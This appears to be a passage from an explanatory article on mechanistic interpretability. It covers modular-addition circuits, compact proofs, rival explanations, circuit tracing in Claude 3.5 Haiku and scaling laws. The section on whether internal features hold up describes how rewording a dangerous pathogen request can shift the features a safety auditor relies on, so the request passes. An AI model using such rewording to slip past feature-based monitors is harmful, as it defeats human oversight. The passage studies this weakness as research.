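| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output scores | 70% lower |

The network did better without the parts that the explanation leaves out. That is good evidence that those parts were not doing the work.

The account also helped to explain grokking, a puzzling pattern in training where networks like this one first memorise their examples and only much later, suddenly, start to get new pairs right. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage if it had only the five frequencies. They found that the mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before the sudden improvement. However, they could not predict when the improvement would come, and the analysis took a lot of manual work.

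### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same task need not use the same mechanism. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, varied the design of the network, with p = 59. Some networks appeared to follow Nanda and colleagues' procedure, which they called the Clock. Others seemed to take the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle, and find the slice it falls in, so they called this procedure the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily. For one frequency, the scores are:

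Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is the same for all candidates, so it does not change which one scores highest, but it makes the scores depend on how far apart a and b are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the right answer scores 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 5 + 1, whereas under the Clock it scores 1 for both.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference as a test. They separately examined three of the circles in a network without ordinary attention, the component a transformer uses to weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

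The Pizza also has a predictable weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. With only one circle left, this network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular distances between a and b, as the theory implies. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles was 100% accurate.

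These two procedures did not cover every case, since only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles. A lender that retrains its model therefore cannot assume that an old mechanistic explanation still holds, even if every decision stays the same.

### One algorithm behind both

The example with p = 7 also illustrates a proposal for unifying the two procedures. At frequency 1, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 2, they are 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks narrow down the answer in this way. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which several remainders determine a number. For example, 10 is the only number from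 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. They call the algorithm approximate because the networks use groups of nearby numbers instead of exact remainders.

Their theory predicts that, even in networks nobody has examined yet, the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable lead should grow only with the logarithm of p. They found this pattern in Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks for moduli that differed by several orders of magnitude, including some that were not prime.

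Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and disputed that there are two procedures. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and compared whole groups of neurons instead of single ones. In both networks, the first layer arranged the pairs of numbers in nearly the same disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. A comparison across 703 trained models supported this. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

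That conclusion covers only modular addition, and it assumes that each first-layer neuron adds a wave for a to a wave for b, an assumption that earlier tests support. If the conclusion is right, the field's best-tested mechanistic explanation was partly wrong about the middle step. The explanation's description of the output scores held up because most of the interventions had tested how the network reads off its answer.

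A theory can also address why the circles appear, and *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives them from the task. If a network has learned that the order and grouping of the numbers do not matter, its internal points for them should lie on a closed loop, possibly winding through many dimensions. Such a loop need not look like a circle from every angle, so the theory may be compatible with the many networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circles.

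### Measuring an explanation by the proof it permits

Someone who understands a mechanism can use it to prove things about every possible input, for example that the network refuses anyone with debts of €12,000, whatever their income. Neuron B's total is 10,000 − 12,000 = −2,000 at any income, so B is 0. A is at most 1, so the output total is at most 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which means the network refuses.

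*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a way of measuring explanations. Running a model on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but the proof is very long. A good explanation should permit a shorter one. Gross and colleagues therefore measure the number of arithmetic operations in the proof and how close the accuracy it guarantees comes to the model's true accuracy.

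Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copied each number in proportion to the attention it received. For the list 10, 11, 12, 13, the 13 gets about 71% of the attention, whatever the order.

There are 64⁴, or almost 17 million, possible lists. Because the order hardly matters and the network mixes its inputs in a simple way, a proof only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also group small numbers together, assume the worst case for each group, and replace parts of the network with simpler approximations.

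| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also lump small numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the network | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The first use of the explanation cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. After that, the guarantee weakens quickly as the proof gets shorter. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The method can therefore favour explanations that are faithful to the network, as well as those that allow short proofs.

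The main difficulty in using an explanation to prove something about a network is the small part of the network that the explanation treats as noise. A proof has to assume that the errors from ignoring this part combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts separately, the worst-case error was many times the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out in practice. They also acknowledge that their proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the networks.

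Later work extended the method to networks that learn other algebraic operations, where a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee without a longer proof. People still had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that finds internal features across several layers at once, and tests the idea on small language models that write children's stories. The method gave a meaningful guarantee for some single layers but not for a whole model, because the features affect one another too much.

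The researchers reduced the problem by changing how they trained the crosscoder. When they kept only the most important internal feature at each neuron, the new crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. The explanation still described the story-writing model too loosely to support a proof about its overall behaviour.

### Several mechanisms that pass the same tests

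The history of the Clock suggests that an explanation can pass many tests and still have rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as "both inputs are true". In every case, more than one explanation met the field's standards. Different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, the same parts allowed different interpretations, and several algorithms passed the test of causal abstraction.

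Some differences between rival explanations are harmless. A person can read neuron A as "income is fine" when it is 1 or as "income is a problem" when it is 0. The first reading describes a network that approves if both figures are fine, and the second describes one that refuses if at least one is a problem. Both descriptions pass every interchange intervention, and an applicant would learn the same from either. The choice matters when two explanations differ on which inputs affected the decision or what the network would do after a change. Researchers can then look for an intervention that separates them, although Méloux and colleagues' results mean they may not find one. Méloux and colleagues also point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for each explanation.

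*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper problem with causal abstraction. It proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Such a map can work out the input from the activations and then calculate whatever the algorithm needs, in which case the match would depend on the map's calculations rather than the network's.

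In practice, most researchers allow only linear maps, which add up activations with fixed weights and so can compute little on their own. This restriction assumes that networks store information in a linear form. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its fit.

One response is to count the map's complexity against the explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal framework that scores explanations on both faithfulness and complexity. Compact proofs have a similar effect, because a map that did all the calculating would make the proof longer. Neither approach guarantees a single best explanation, but both would make it harder to present a complicated map as a discovery about the network.

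### Criteria for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out four criteria that distinguish mechanistic explanations from other kinds:

- They are *model-level*: they explain the network itself, not the larger system in which people use it.
- They are *ontic*: they refer to things that really exist in the network, not merely to whatever helps someone predict it.
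- They are *causal-mechanistic*: they trace how one step leads to the next, from the input to the output.
- They are *falsifiable*: a test could show them to be wrong.

The account of neurons A and B meets all four criteria. CoBoT's boxes are falsifiable, at least if someone uses them to predict new decisions. They are not ontic, because Müller and colleagues do not claim that the boxes correspond to anything in the network. SHAP's "Income: −½" fails the third criterion because it leaves out every step between the income and the refusal.

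These criteria determine which explanations are of the right kind, but not which of two rivals is better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), compares explanations on qualities that philosophers of science value in theories, including accuracy, precision and simplicity. It favours compact proofs because they test for all three. A vague explanation gives a weak guarantee, and a complicated one gives a long proof.

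### Tracing a language model's steps

A language model performs many more tasks than a network that only adds two numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling. They used a method that *Circuit Tracing* had introduced on an 18-layer model. The method replaces the model's neurons with features that are easier to interpret, 30 million of them in this case. For a given prompt, the researchers graph how these features influence one another and the answer, remove those with little influence, and group similar ones by hand.

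In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". The graph suggested that the model uses two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a direct shortcut, rather than memorisation alone. Because the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation on the original model by suppressing the features for Texas and activating those for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as the two-step explanation predicts.

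The researchers also traced how the model wrote a rhyming couplet. Before starting the second line, it activated features for possible final words, such as "rabbit" and "habit". Changing these features at the line break changed the last word, but changing them elsewhere had no effect. They found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these successful cases, which include the published examples, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Each graph also contains "error nodes", which account for the difference between the substitute model and the original but which nobody can interpret. The method takes the model's attention as given, so it does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

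A substitute model can differ considerably from the original. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that its best substitute for another model reached a token accuracy of 59%, which it describes as consistent with Anthropic's results. Each graph also applies to only one prompt, so the Dallas graph is a mechanistic explanation of one output, not a theory of how Claude answers questions about geography.

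### Do the internal features hold up?

A safety auditor might rely on a model's internal features to recognise a dangerous request. In an example from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), the features for one sentence concern culturing a pathogen. After a small change in wording, the features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

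Ladner and Althoff tested this on five families of language models. They listed the 20 strongest internal features before and after a change in wording, then divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Two lists with ten features in common would score 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows the results for two of the models, at the layer where each had the least overlap. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations, and a transcoder approximates what the layer's neurons compute.

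| Model and substitute | One word replaced with a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The substitutes are only part of the cause. GPT-2's own prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the smallest edits, so some of its internal features probably should have changed too. But an auditor who reads "workplace culture" cannot tell whether the model processed the sentence differently or the substitute failed.

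Ladner and Althoff also calculated the first guaranteed limits on how much a substitute can differ from the original when someone replaces words with synonyms. The gap grew in later layers of GPT-2, where they doubted that meaningful interpretation was still possible. A different training method reduced the guaranteed limit for one layer by about 90%. Even so, the 20 strongest features included only two or three that they could prove would stay among the strongest. The guarantees cover one layer at a time because the programs that calculate them cannot yet handle a whole language model.

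Anthropic has looked for broader regularities. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays the company's announcements, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. This finding covers more than one prompt, so it is closer to a theory, but it is far less specific than the account of modular addition.

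Language models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can already infer some things from a small network's weights, may eventually do much of the work that Nanda and colleagues did by hand. Barez and colleagues treat such automation as one of six directions for the field. They also consider it an open question whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to catch the serious failures that tests of behaviour miss.

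### Scaling laws

Some of the most successful general predictions about neural networks involve no mechanism at all. A *scaling law* relates a model's average prediction error, or loss, to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used. For size, a common form is:

L(N) = E + A/N^α

N is the number of weights, and E is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model. Researchers estimate E, A and α from models they have already trained. Suppose E is 1, α is 0.3 and a model with a million weights has a loss of 3. Each tenfold increase in size then halves the part of the loss above 1, so the law predicts a loss of about 2 for ten million weights and 1.5 for a hundred million.

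Such a law is easy to test and makes predictions about models that nobody has built. In these respects it is a better theory than a set of boxes that someone adjusts after every surprise. But it predicts only an average. Nanda and colleagues cite findings that language models improve abruptly on many tests while their loss falls smoothly, and they note that the loss does not explain the abrupt changes.

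The scaling law is even less informative about single decisions. Two lenders could train models of the same size on the same data and get the same average error, but one model might approve an applicant whom the other refuses. The law is consistent with both decisions. To explain the difference, someone would have to compare how the two models process her application.
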